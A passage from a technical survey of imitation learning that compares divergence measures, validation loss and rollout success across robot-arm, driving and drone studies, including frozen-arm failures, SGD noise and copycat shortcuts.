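Behavior cloning with the log loss reduces forward KL, and other established methods reduce other f-divergences. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains the policy to fool a classifier, which minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between state-action distributions, apart from a bonus for randomness. DAgger reduces the upper limit on total variation that appears in the bound above. In Ke and colleagues' experiments with several equally good solutions, policies trained on reverse KL settled on one solution, while those trained on forward KL or Jensen–Shannon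 blended the solutions unsafely.

An engineer should evaluate a learner trained in this way with a new classifier trained on new rollouts, or with a different distance measure. The accuracy of the classifier used in training falls as the policy learns to fool it, even if harmful differences remain.

### Choosing hyperparameters without a reward

If on-policy divergence measures imitation well, it should identify good learners when no reward is available. *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* (Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2021) tested this with more than 10,000 simulated agents. Hyperparameters are settings, such as network size and learning rate, that an engineer fixes before training. Researchers commonly choose them by comparing the agents' rewards. Hussenot and colleagues object that anyone who had the reward could train on it directly instead of using imitation.

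The study used five tasks in which simulated bodies walk or run and four in which a simulated hand turns a pen, opens a door, hammers a nail or moves an object. On each task, it trained agents by behavior cloning, by an adversarial method similar to GAIL, and by a method that reduces an upper bound on Wasserstein distance. It ran each method with 100 random combinations of settings, repeating each combination five times. To simulate an engineer's search, it drew 25 of the 100 combinations, selected the policy with the best score on a substitute for reward, and looked up that policy's true reward. It repeated this procedure 100 times for each substitute.

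Their on-policy measure was the Wasserstein distance between the states in ten of the learner's rollouts and those in the demonstrations, with every coordinate scaled to a standard deviation of 1. It was the best measure for selecting policies under all three training methods. When they also used it to choose the training method, the selected policies got about as much reward as the demonstrator in both the walking and hand tasks.

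The squared error of the actions on expert data did worse, although selecting by it still reached at least 75% of the expert's score in some cases. It also tended to select behavior cloning even where another method was better, probably because behavior cloning minimizes that same error. In its appendix, *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* also tested how well each measure ranked policies whose returns were spread evenly from poor to good. State divergence again did best, both in rank correlation with the true return and in separating policies above 75% of the expert's performance from the rest.

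Two other substitutes required rollouts. One was a novelty score, the error of a network trained on the expert's states, which is large in unfamiliar states. It worked well for walking but less well for the hand, and Hussenot and colleagues suggest that the hand's more varied start states may be the reason. The other was the reward learned by the imitation algorithm, which was usually worse than action error. In the adversarial method, that reward changes during training, so values from different runs are hard to compare. The usefulness of rollouts therefore depended heavily on what was measured in them.

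Choosing settings by measuring divergence on the task itself was more reliable than copying them from another task. For the adversarial method, settings chosen on a one-legged hopping task gave 119% of the expert's return on that task but 8% on the door task, on a scale where a random policy scores zero. State divergence was also useful for deciding when to stop training, and computing it against held-out demonstrations rather than training ones made little difference.

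These results support using state divergence to choose among candidates, with some limits. On the hand tasks, when the training method was fixed, selecting by the true reward still gave much better policies than selecting by any substitute, so state divergence often missed the best candidate. All nine tasks were simulations with the full state available. Hussenot and colleagues leave imperfect demonstrations, hidden states and camera images as open problems. On a real robot, ten rollouts for every candidate would also take a long time.

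Boborzi and colleagues propose using their transition-based KL for the same purpose, by choosing the policy with the lowest value. They report that their method's advantage over earlier ones is largest when the true reward is unavailable for selection. Their measure needs density models of the expert's transitions, and these models can overfit when there are few demonstrations. They add random noise to the states, reduce it during training, and say that this lets them fit a model to a single expert trajectory.

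Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, address the selection problem without running the learner, so their score is not an on-policy divergence. It does use an expert-against-expert baseline: for each recorded state, they find similar states in other parts of the successful recordings and measure how much the actions there differ from each other. A deviation by the learner within this range does not lower the score. The range is narrow where the recordings agree, as when placing an object precisely, and wide where they differ, as when moving through free space. A larger deviation lowers the score for that step and, through a running product, for all later steps, since the learner might never have reached those states.

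On eight simulated manipulation tasks, they used ten held-out demonstrations to rank 12 saved versions of the policy from each training run. The average correlation with task success was 0.83 for their score, 0.52 for the validation loss and −0.22 for the squared action error. The 95% interval for the validation loss ran from 0.01 to 0.93, so their score's advantage over it is uncertain in this setting. When successful policy rollouts replaced the demonstrations as reference data, the correlation was 0.79 for their score and −0.10 for the validation loss. The running product assumes that a large deviation makes the rest of the recording less relevant, but only a rollout can show whether the learner would have recovered.

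## Good predictions and failed rollouts in robot manipulation

People who test learners on real robot arms usually count how often the robot finishes its task rather than estimate a distance between state distributions. Success rates still give a lower bound on the divergence. If the expert succeeds in a fraction $p$ of runs and the learner in a fraction $q$ from the same start states, the total variation distance between their trajectory distributions is at least $p-q$. For a learner that succeeds in 3% of runs where the expert would always succeed, this distance is at least 0.97. Equal success rates don't mean that two policies visit the same states, because the policies may take different routes or fail in different ways.

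### Four policies and a green ball

In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained policies to control an SO-101, a small robot arm that costs a few hundred dollars in parts. The arm had 30 seconds to pick up a green ball alongside two red ones and drop it in a basket. The policies used two camera images and the arm's joint positions as input. Cowling recorded 225 demonstrations by steering the arm with a second one, held out 25, and trained policies on 12, 25, 50, 100 or 200 of the rest.

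All four kinds of policy use *action chunking*, which means they predict a series of future actions and carry out some or all of them before taking a new observation. ACT and Diffusion Policy were trained from scratch. ACT is a transformer that outputs the series directly, while Diffusion Policy generates it by gradually removing noise. SmolVLA and the larger $\pi_{0.5}$ also take a written instruction, and both had been pretrained on recordings from other robots before Cowling trained their action-producing part on his task. That part uses *flow matching*, a relative of diffusion in which the network predicts the direction from noise towards the clean actions.

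He trained Diffusion Policy on two versions of the demonstrations, one as recorded and one without the pause before the operator first moved.

| Policy | Steps executed before looking again | Success, 12 demonstrations | Success, 200 demonstrations | Runs that never started, all data sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 100 | 1 of 40 | 35 of 40 | 0% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 50 | 16 of 40 | 29 of 40 | 0% |
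| SmolVLA | 50 | 2 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 47% |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | 24 | 0 of 20 | 12 of 30 | 10% |
| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed | 24 | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 96% |

In the validation study mentioned earlier, Cowling compared hold-out scores with rollouts for 82 of these models. The four training losses are on different scales, so he also computed an *action error* for every model:

$$\frac{1}{NKJ}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\big|\hat a_{n,k,j}-a_{n,k,j}\big|$$

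Here $N$ is the number of scored frames, $K$ is the number of steps the policy executes between observations, and $J$ is the six joints. The formula compares the predicted joint positions $\hat a$ with the demonstrated ones $a$.

### Lower error and worse results

Within each kind of policy, models with lower action error tended to succeed more often. But models trained on more demonstrations had both lower error and more success. To see how strong the correlation would be if the error contained no information beyond the number of demonstrations, Cowling simulated rollouts in which every model trained on the same number of demonstrations had the same chance of success.

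| Policy | Rank correlation of error with success | Expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Among models trained on the same demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

The first two columns of numbers nearly agree, so an engineer who knew how many demonstrations a model was trained on would have learned almost nothing more from its error. A likely reason is that more demonstrations cover the ball positions more densely. The typical held-out ball lay 19 mm from the nearest training ball with 12 demonstrations and 5 mm away with 200.

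None of the correlations in the last column differs reliably from zero. For most of the policies, this is weak evidence against action error, because their models' results may have differed mostly by chance. Each model usually had ten rollouts, and when Cowling tested the same model twice, the two counts differed by two successes on average. The evidence is stronger for SmolVLA, whose models differed by more than chance would explain. At 200 demonstrations, four SmolVLA models trained on identical data started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten rollouts, while their action errors differed by about 1%.

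Across different kinds of policy, those with lower action error tended to succeed less often, the reverse of the expected order. At 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation between action error and success over the five rows was +0.90. Untrimmed Diffusion Policy had the lowest error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts over all data sizes.

The reversal is partly an artefact of the formula, because predictions get worse further into the future and $K$ corresponds to 3.3 seconds for ACT but only 0.8 seconds for Diffusion Policy. The correlation also uses only five items, and 5 of the 120 possible orderings would give +0.90 or higher. The result is good evidence that we cannot rank these policies by action error, but not that accurate prediction makes a robot perform worse.

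SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ allow a fairer comparison because both execute 50 steps at a time. With 200 demonstrations, their action errors were nearly the same (4.98 and 5.11), but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of rollouts and $\pi_{0.5}$ in 73%. Almost all of that difference came from rollouts in which SmolVLA's arm never moved.

### Arms that never left the rest pose

Cowling counted a run as started if any arm joint turned by at least 60 degrees. This threshold separated the runs clearly. No joint turned more than 47 degrees in the runs that failed the test, and at least one joint turned 108 degrees or more in every run that passed. In the runs that failed, the commanded positions also stayed near the rest pose, so the motors did not cause the lack of movement.

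The rollouts probably fail because of how the recordings begin. The operator waited a median of 2.8 seconds (84 frames) before moving, and these pauses made up 17.4% of all frames. During a pause, the correct prediction is to hold still.

Suppose a policy predicts one step at a time and copies the operator perfectly, except that it holds still at the frame where the operator first moves. The average demonstration has 514 frames, so the policy's accuracy on expert data is 513/514, or 99.8%. In its own rollout, it stays at rest from that frame until time runs out, because the camera image doesn't change and so the prediction doesn't either. This is the earlier fork-in-the-road example, with the fork a few seconds into the run. Over the length of a demonstration, the operator is at rest 17.4% of the time and the policy is at rest throughout, so the total variation distance between their state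 distributions is about 0.83.

A held-out set of demonstrations includes the moment when the arm starts to move, but no frames in which it has already waited too long, because the operator always moved in time. Cowling points out that the waiting frames even favor a policy that tends to freeze, since holding still is correct in nearly all of them.

A policy that copied the pause accurately would almost never freeze an arm for 30 seconds. Suppose all waiting frames look alike and the policy starts moving with probability 1/84 at each one. It then waits 2.8 seconds on average and has about a 2 in 100,000 chance of still waiting after 900 frames. The frozen policies must have either learned a far lower probability of moving or favored waiting more on the test bench images than on the recordings.

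Some evidence supports the second possibility. The tests took place in dimmer light than the recordings. When Cowling ran five untrimmed Diffusion Policy models in brighter light, they started in 16 of 50 rollouts, compared with 2 of 50 in dim light. SmolVLA hardly changed, with 36 starts in bright light and 32 in dim light.

The number of steps that a policy predicts may partly explain why some policies froze and others did not. Diffusion Policy predicts 48 steps and SmolVLA 50, so at the start of a typical recording their entire training target is an arm at rest. ACT predicts 100 steps, which is longer than the pause, so its target includes the arm starting to move. Cowling treats this explanation as incomplete because $\pi_{0.5}$ also predicts 50 steps and learned from the same untrimmed recordings, but never froze. Researchers on self-driving cars call a similar fault the inertia problem,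 in which a stopped car tends to stay stopped.

### Cutting the pause out of the recordings

Cowling used the trimmed data to test the cause directly. He compared Diffusion Policies trained on the untrimmed and trimmed data at four combinations of data size and seed (the number that fixes the randomness in training). The untrimmed models succeeded in 2 of 40 rollouts (5%), and the trimmed models in 34 of 70 (49%). The trimmed models scored slightly worse on their own hold-outs, so those scores did not predict the large improvement in rollouts. The two sets of hold-out scores are not strictly comparable, because he had trimmed the hold-outs too and they therefore contain different frames.

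Because he tested the two groups on different days, a change in the equipment could have caused the difference. To check, he retrained an untrimmed model and tested it alongside the trimmed ones. The untrimmed model failed to start in 9 of 10 rollouts.

However, the pause does not always freeze the arm. Cowling retrained two other untrimmed models with a method that averages the network's weights over time, and they started in 12 of 20 rollouts, compared with 2 of 20 for the matching models trained without it. He cannot tell whether the averaging helped or the new training runs turned out differently by chance. The pause is likely the cause of SmolVLA's failures too, but this is unproven because he never retrained it on trimmed data.

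He proposes testing for the fault offline by showing each policy the opening frames of the held-out demonstrations and checking whether its predicted actions would move the arm within a second. He has not yet tried this.

### Once the arm moves

Among SmolVLA rollouts in which the arm started, the correlation between a model's held-out action error and its success was −0.81. The correlation between that error and how often the arm started was only −0.18. Cowling concludes that held-out error tracks performance well when the arm starts.

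The number of demonstrations might explain much of the −0.81 correlation, as it might for the other correlations within a policy. When SmolVLA was trained on 200 demonstrations instead of 12, its success among started runs rose from 11% to 71% and its action error fell. Cowling does not report the correlation separately for models trained on the same data. Some of the success rates are also based on few runs. With 25 demonstrations, only 12 of 40 rollouts started.

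Diffusion Policy diverged in a different way. Cowling trained two models from different seeds on 100 trimmed demonstrations, and both usually closed the gripper in the wrong place on the first attempt. One recovered well enough to reach the ball in 7 of 10 rollouts and succeeded in 6. The other reached it in 2 of 20 and never succeeded. Their first attempts were about equally poor, so the difference came from what they did afterwards, in states their own mistakes had produced. The two learners on the paved shoulder differ in the same way, although two models are too few to show how often this happens.

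### One task, one arm and one operator

These results come from one task on one arm in one laboratory, and Cowling is the sole author of both studies. He recorded the demonstrations, ran the tests and scored them knowing which model was running. He later checked his scores against the recordings and corrected 27 of 1,340. Every model of a given kind trained for the same number of steps regardless of how much data it had, so those with 200 demonstrations trained on each frame about one-seventeenth as often as those with 12. Some policies that seemed to stop improving may only have needed longer training.

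Work on another robot supports the general finding but involves a different failure. Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*, trained 281 policies for a five-fingered hand that unplugs a network cable from one socket and plugs it into another. In about 1,700 trials on the robot, they found no consistent relationship between validation loss and success. They then tested 67 scores computed on held-out recordings, and accepted a correlation only if it remained significant after correction for multiple testing and kept its sign when they removed any single policy.

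Only five of the scores passed, and only for 21 insertion policies of one type. All five describe how short, direct and smooth the hand's predicted path is, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.80. Abbas and colleagues explain that a policy whose predictions jitter from frame to frame makes the hand hover and misalign at the socket. They found no score that predicted how often the hand picked up the connector. They suggest that grasps fail at first contact, and a replayed recording can't show how the connector would have responded to the learner's own touch.

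### A loss that rises while the actions improve

For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, validation loss was a misleading measure even of training progress. Cowling scored ten saved versions from each of 70 training runs of ACT, Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA. For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, the validation loss was lowest at the first saved version for every amount of data, then rose to between 2 and 5.3 times that value. Meanwhile, the action error stayed about level with few demonstrations and fell with many, by up to 29% for Diffusion Policy and 12% for SmolVLA.

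The two scores can move apart because the loss of a diffusion policy does not measure the action it finally outputs. In training, the computer adds noise of a random strength to a demonstrated action, and the network has to predict that noise. In a simplified version with one joint, let $a$ be the demonstrated action, $\sigma$ the strength of the noise, and $x=a+\sigma\epsilon$ the noisy action, where $\epsilon$ is a standard normal random number. Predicting the noise amounts to making a guess $\hat a$ at the clean action, and the squared error of the prediction is

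$$\left(\frac{x-a}{\sigma}-\frac{x-\hat a}{\sigma}\right)^2=\frac{(\hat a-a)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Early in training, the network might leave a slightly noisy action almost unchanged. Its error is then about 1 on average at every low noise level. Suppose the full denoising process then ends 0.08 units from the right action. Later, the network has memorized its training actions and pulls every noisy input towards the nearest suitable one. If that action is 0.05 units from the right one, the output has improved, but the squared error at a noise level of $\sigma=0.01$ has risen to $0.05^2/0.01^2=25$.

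Drawing on earlier work on diffusion policies, Cowling attributes the rising loss to this kind of memorization. SmolVLA is trained with flow matching, which has a similar objective, and this would explain why it behaved the same way. ACT's loss directly measures error in the actions, and for ACT the two scores agreed.

If he had stopped each Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA run at its lowest validation loss, training would have ended after a tenth of its planned length, when the action error was up to 41% higher than at the end of the full run. He recommends using action error to decide when to stop, but he tested only the final versions on the robot, so it is still unknown whether success follows action error during a training run. In an earlier experiment he cites, ACT's success in simulation rose by more than 15% while its validation loss changed by 2%.

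When there are several good motions, action error penalizes a policy for choosing a different one from the operator. It also gives every frame equal weight, and Cowling notes that error measured only on the critical parts of a demonstration correlates better with success.

### Choosing a saved policy in robomimic

The best-known evidence against selecting policies by validation loss is five years old and comes from simulation. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, released the demonstrations and code known as robomimic. In their simulated tasks, they ran every saved version of a policy 50 times and compared the most successful one with the one that had the lowest validation loss. The latter did between 10% and 100% worse. (Cowling's summary gives 50% to 100% and places the result on a real robot.)

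Holding out 30% of the demonstrations for validation, instead of 10%, did not make the validation loss a good guide to success. With 30% held out, the best saved policies put a square nut on a rod in 80.7% of runs, while those with the lowest validation loss did so in 2.7%. On a task in which two arms pass a hammer between them, the figures were 64.0% and 0.7%. The validation loss was typically lowest early in training, and success often kept rising as the loss rose.

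Picking the best of many noisy results exaggerates the winner's success. Each of these training runs had 40 saved versions. If every version truly succeeded 70% of the time and was scored on 50 rollouts, the highest of the 40 scores would average about 84%. That 14-point excess is far too small to explain a 78-point gap. Subtracting it still leaves 64 points, so the total variation distance between the two selected policies' trajectory distributions is above 0.6, and at least one of them must be more than 0.3 from the expert's.

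Mandlekar and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference between the training objective and task success. Their set-up suggests a more specific reason, although they did not test it. The policies output a mixture of bell curves over actions, which engineers normally train with the log loss. In rollouts, Mandlekar and colleagues replaced the learned width of each curve with a tiny fixed value, so the robot carried out an action very close to the center of one curve. Suppose the center is 0.05 units from the demonstrated action. If the curve's standard deviation shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01 during training, the log loss rises from about −1.3 to 8.8, while the robot's action stays practically the same. The loss would then have risen because of a learned width that the rollout did not use.

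Foster and colleagues' guarantee for the log loss is consistent with this result, because it limits the return gap only when the loss over a whole demonstration is close to its minimum. A high loss does not imply a bad rollout, and even the lowest loss among 40 saved policies may be too high for the guarantee to limit the gap.

### Training noise that moves the reward

Performance in rollouts can change greatly during training without a matching change in validation loss. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) trained networks to control simulated walking and running bodies under conditions chosen to make imitation easy. The expert was deterministic, the network could represent its policy, and there were 1,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each. The validation loss fell smoothly, but the reward in rollouts swung widely during training, even between versions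 of the network one training step apart.

These swings came from *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), the standard training method. It updates the network using a small random batch of examples at a time, so each update is somewhat noisy. To rule out a shortage of data, Block and colleagues supplied new demonstrations at every update, and the swings persisted. Larger networks and standard ways of preventing overfitting did not remove them either. Larger batches and smaller updates reduced them, which points to the noise as the cause.

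A one-dimensional example shows how such small changes can matter. Let the state change by $x'=x+u$, and let the expert always play $u=0$, so that a run starting at $x=1$ stays there. One learner plays $u=0.01x$ and another plays $u=-0.01x$. Both have a squared error of 0.0001 on the expert's states. After 1,000 steps, the first learner's state is about 21,000 and the second's is almost zero. If reward falls with distance from zero, the second learner does better than the expert, although it too has diverged from the expert's state. A noisy update that moves the learner's coefficient across zero hardly changes the loss, but it determines whether the state grows or shrinks during the rollout.

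Block and colleagues prove that the worst case can be this severe by constructing a task in which the learner's policy differs from the expert's by a function with slope at most $\delta$. The learner's squared-error loss is at most of order $H\delta^2$, but its return gap can be at least of order $H(e^{cH\delta}-1)$ for some constant $c>0$.

Contact with the ground can have an even more abrupt effect, because a small change in a step may decide whether the body falls. Block and colleagues model this as a cliff, where the reward drops sharply once a network parameter is more than a set distance from its ideal value. Training noise keeps the parameter moving around that value. With a learning rate of 0.02, unit noise and a cliff 0.1 away, the parameter is beyond the cliff about 32% of the time, even though the average loss is 0.005.

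Their remedy is to run an average of the network's recent weights instead of the latest ones. After each update, the average $\tilde\theta$ moves a small fraction $\gamma$ of the way towards the new weights $\theta$:

$$\tilde\theta_{t+1}=(1-\gamma)\,\tilde\theta_t+\gamma\,\theta_{t+1}$$

In the cliff example with $\gamma=0.001$, the averaged parameter typically stays within about 0.02 of the ideal value and almost never crosses the edge. For the simulated bodies, averaging greatly reduced the swings and never lowered performance.

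On Cowling's arm, the same averaging made no measurable difference to $\pi_{0.5}$, which succeeded in 33 of 50 rollouts with it and 34 of 50 without. Cowling explains that the updates had become very small by the end of training, so the latest and averaged weights were nearly the same. This fits Block and colleagues' finding that the swings fade as the updates shrink. ACT's updates stayed the same size throughout training, so it is more likely than $\pi_{0.5}$ to benefit from averaging, but Cowling did not try averaging with ACT.

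The size of the effect also depends on the task. Block and colleagues saw milder swings in reward with some of the simulated bodies, and they report an independent check in which a simulated quadcopter was hardly affected. They measured reward, not the states visited. But with the expert and task fixed, average reward can change only if the learner visits different states or acts differently in them. Large swings in reward therefore mean that the learner's state-action distribution changed sharply while its error on expert data stayed almost constant.

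## Shortcuts in the input that improve accuracy and worsen rollouts

Extra input usually improves a learner's predictions, but it can also make the learner's rollouts worse. The input that most often causes this is the learner's recent past: its last action, its speed, or earlier camera images that reveal either one. Experts change actions only occasionally, so in recordings the previous action predicts the next one very well. In a rollout, the previous action is the learner's own, so a learner that relies on this pattern tends to repeat a wrong action.

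### A car that never brakes

Suppose a traffic light alternates between 20 steps of green and 20 steps of red. The expert throttles on green and brakes on red. The learner's camera misreads the color in 10% of steps, at random. A learner that receives only this reading does best by following it, which matches the expert in 90% of steps.

If the input also includes the previous action, a policy that repeats it is right in 38 of the 40 steps in each cycle, or 95%, because the expert's action changes only twice. No policy using only the camera reading and the previous action can predict better. In the recordings, when the last action was throttle and the camera reads red, either the light is still green and the reading is false, which happens 1.9 times per cycle on average (19 steps at 10%), or the light has just turned red, which happens 0.9 times (one step at 90%). The expert's next action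 is therefore more likely to be throttle, so the most accurate policy ignores the camera. The same arithmetic applies when the last action was to brake.

This policy never brakes in a rollout that begins with the throttle on, and never moves the car in one that begins with the brake on. More recordings would not help, because even unlimited data could not produce a better predictor.

| | Camera only | Camera and last action |
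|---|---|---|
| Expert-data accuracy | 90% | 95% |
| On-policy action disagreement | 10% | 50% |
| Total variation between state distributions | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| At a red light | brakes within two steps 99% of the time | never brakes |

The state consists of the light's color and the previous action, and the right-hand column applies when the learner starts with the throttle on. The failure is less extreme if the learner samples its action from the probabilities it has learned. It would then brake about a third of the time when the light is red and its previous action was to throttle, and it would take about three and a half steps on average to respond to the light.

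### Causal confusion

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a similar car whose camera also shows the dashboard, where a lamp lights up whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on these images can predict braking from the lamp, although the lamp is an effect of braking. With the dashboard covered, the same network has to find the pedestrian in the road. They call the fault *causal misidentification*, now better known as causal confusion: the learner relies on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it. Switching the lamp on by hand would expose the mistake, because the expert would not brake in response.

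To induce reliance on a shortcut, researchers trained pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations and gave one network in each pair the previous action as an extra input. The tasks were driving a car up a hill, one-legged hopping and three Atari games, in which the previous action was drawn on the screen as a number. All the networks reached nearly zero error on held-out expert data. Those with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward as their counterparts or never reached it. In Pong, the network with the extra input had the lower validation loss and the lower reward.

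The extra input in these tests was artificial, but de Haan and colleagues also reproduce results by Wang and others from a realistic driving game. Two networks were identical except that one also received the car's past positions. That network had the better validation score (0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better), but when driving it covered only about half the distance (145 against 269) and had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4), although the collision counts varied widely.

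Their remedy treats each of $n$ input components as either a cause of the expert's action or not, which gives $2^n$ possible sets of causes. They train one network with random subsets of the components hidden, so that it can act on any subset. They then choose a subset by asking the expert about states where the resulting policies disagree most, or by running the policies and comparing rewards. Both methods need information beyond the original recordings.

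### Copycat policies

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) studies the case where the misleading input is the expert's previous action, which it calls the *copycat problem*. Wen, Lin and colleagues expect the problem when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the learner can infer past actions from its observations. Two successive images are often enough to infer a past action.

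One experiment used six simulated bodies, hid the velocities, and gave the learner the joint positions at the last two steps. To detect copying, a separate network predicted a policy's next action from its previous nine. For the hopping body, the network's squared error was 0.0086 on the expert's runs and 0.0011 on the learner's. The learner's actions were more predictable than the expert's on all six tasks, and the more predictable they were, the less reward the learner tended to earn. Some learners never got the running body to move.

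Their remedy is to train a second network to recover the previous action from the learner's internal features, and to train the learner to prevent this. Removing everything about the previous action would also remove information needed to predict the next one. They therefore give the second network the next action too, so the learner has to discard only the information about the previous action that the next action doesn't provide.

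| Hopping body | Squared error on expert data | Reward in rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary behavior cloning | 0.0009 | 293 |
| Remove everything about the previous action | 0.0146 | between the other two |
| Remove only what the next action does not share | 0.0095 | 683 |

The third policy had more than ten times the prediction error of ordinary cloning but earned more than twice the reward. Wen and colleagues rank the second policy's reward but give no figure. Adding a limit on the total information in the features brought the reward to 1,086, still well below the expert's 1,780.

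The results do not support simply removing the history. Ordinary cloning from two frames earned more reward than cloning from one on five of the six tasks, because the second frame also shows how fast the body is moving. On the running body, reward rose from −38 to 820. Wen and colleagues report that their method did not yet significantly improve results with camera images.

### Cars that stay stopped

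The copycat failure can keep a car stationary as well as keep it moving. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, Santana and colleagues, 2019) calls this the *inertia problem*. A car waiting at a red light stays still in nearly every recorded frame, so a network that receives the car's speed as input learns to associate low speed with not accelerating. Once the network stops the car, it may not start it again. The robot arms that never left their rest pose failed in a similar way, but the pause in their recordings came at the start.

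"Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving" reports tests of networks trained in CARLA, a driving simulator, on 2, 10, 50 or 100 hours of driving by a program with full knowledge of the scene. A run counted as an inertia failure if the network did not try to use the throttle for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out. The share of runs with inertia failures rose with the amount of training data, and networks trained on only 10 hours did best in most conditions. The paper's explanation is that more hours mostly added more of the same common situations.

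Removing the speed input is a poor remedy, because a network given only a single image cannot determine whether the car needs to speed up or slow down. Codevilla and colleagues instead trained the network to also predict speed from the image, so that its features would include visual cues such as free road ahead. Some cars still failed to start moving again after stopping, but in a town and weather the network had not trained on, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic.

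### A drone that repeats its last command

The problem persists with newer architectures. Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, trained a flow-matching policy to fly a simulated drone through forests, using about 5.5 million frames from an expert with privileged information. The median error in the first commanded velocity was only 0.02 metres per second on held-out frames, but the policy completed none of 60 missions.

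The input included the last command sent to the drone, so Lee swapped inputs between frames to see what the policy was using. Replacing the last command with that of another frame changed the output by a median of 0.85 metres per second. Replacing the camera image or the goal changed it by 0.01. On the expert's flights, the last command was within about 0.02 metres per second of the next one, so repeating it would have given roughly the same error as the trained policy. Comparing a learner's held-out error with that of a rule that repeats the last action takes almost no computation, and here it would have shown that the low error was little evidence that the policy could fly well.

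Withholding the last command did not fix the policy, which copied the measured velocity instead. One round of DAgger raised success to 21.1% of 180 missions, but a second round lowered it to 12.8%. Four further attempts, including hiding inputs and giving extra weight to frames where the action changes, reached 11.1% to 15.6%. A separate safety program that kept a record of obstacles and overrode dangerous commands raised the first DAgger policy's success to 52.2%, without removing the shortcut. These results come from one author at a company, in simulation, with one training run per method, so the ranking of the remedies is uncertain. The swap test is stronger evidence because it changes one input at a time.

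Other recent remedies address different shortcuts. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where the expert looked to direct the network towards the relevant parts of an image, but is not designed for the copycat problem. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) models which components of the current observation influence the action, but only within a single time step. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues present an earlier method that decides which inputs to hide by varying the state in which a run starts. It needs neither a reward nor further answers from the expert, and under certain assumptions it never hides an input that influences the expert. They tested it on two simple control tasks.

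### When more expert data is enough

Spencer and colleagues dispute the causal explanation and attribute these failures to too little data or a policy that cannot represent the expert, made worse by the feedback from the learner's actions to its inputs. In the experiments by de Haan and colleagues, the learner could observe every variable, so no hidden variable influenced both the input and the expert's action. With unlimited data covering every combination of inputs, behavior cloning would learn the right rule. When Spencer and colleagues repeated such experiments with better optimization and different networks, behavior cloning gave reasonable results.

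The traffic-light example partly supports them. If the camera never misread the light, following the light would be right at every step and beat copying. But a learner with an imperfect camera will copy no matter how much data it has, so whether collecting more recordings helps depends on what the learner can perceive and represent. Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes on this basis. Let $\varepsilon$ be the expert-data error and $C$ the largest ratio, over all states, of the learner's probability of being in a state to the expert's.

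| Regime | Can the learner represent the expert? | Does the expert visit the learner's states? | What is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | yes | not required | more recordings and a flexible policy |
| Goldilocks | no | yes, so $C$ is finite | the same recordings and a simulator |
| Hard | no | no, so $C$ is infinite | an expert to query during training |

In the easy regime, enough data can drive $\varepsilon$ to zero. In the other two, some error remains. A finite $C$ limits the damage, because a state where the learner errs can be at most $C$ times as common in its rollouts as in the recordings. The on-policy action disagreement is therefore at most $C\varepsilon$, and with recoverability $u$ the return gap satisfies

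$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \min\big(C\,u\,H\,\varepsilon,\ H^2\varepsilon\big)$$

In the traffic-light example, the copying policy is at a red light having just throttled in half of its steps, and the expert is in that state in one step out of 40. So $C$ is 20, and the bound $C\varepsilon$ is 1, which rules nothing out. For the camera-only policy, $C$ is 2.8.

To remove the factor of $C$, Spencer and colleagues run the learner in a simulator, estimate how common each state is in its rollouts, and weight the recorded steps to match. After a rollout of the copying policy, the recorded step where the light has just turned red counts 20 times. Braking on a red reading is now the better prediction by 18 to 2, so the next policy uses the camera. Each new policy changes the weights, so the procedure has to repeat. The camera-only policy is stable under this repetition because following the camera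 is still the best choice under the weights from its own rollouts. The resulting policy would have lower accuracy on the original recordings but drive far better. In general, the guaranteed gap is $uH(\varepsilon+\gamma)$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the weighted error and $\gamma$ is the error in the estimated weights.

They speculate that the middle regime is common in practice, but their tests could not establish this. On the usual simulated benchmarks, behavior cloning from 25 demonstrations scored close to the expert (5,349 points against 5,496 for the two-legged walker), so reweighting could improve it very little. They conclude that such benchmarks are too easy to show the failures that engineers see on real machines.

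### An expert who knows more than the learner

Sometimes the learner cannot represent the expert's policy because the expert has information that the learner lacks. A human driver may notice something the cameras miss, and engineers often train a camera-based policy to imitate a program that knows the exact position of every object. Giving the learner a history can help it infer what it cannot see, but Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) show in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* why this can fail when the learner trains only on recordings.

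In the paper's simplest example, one of five levers is correct for the whole run. The expert knows which one and usually pulls it. The learner doesn't know, but after each pull it receives feedback on whether that lever was correct, and the feedback is sometimes false. In principle, the learner can try levers until it finds the correct one.

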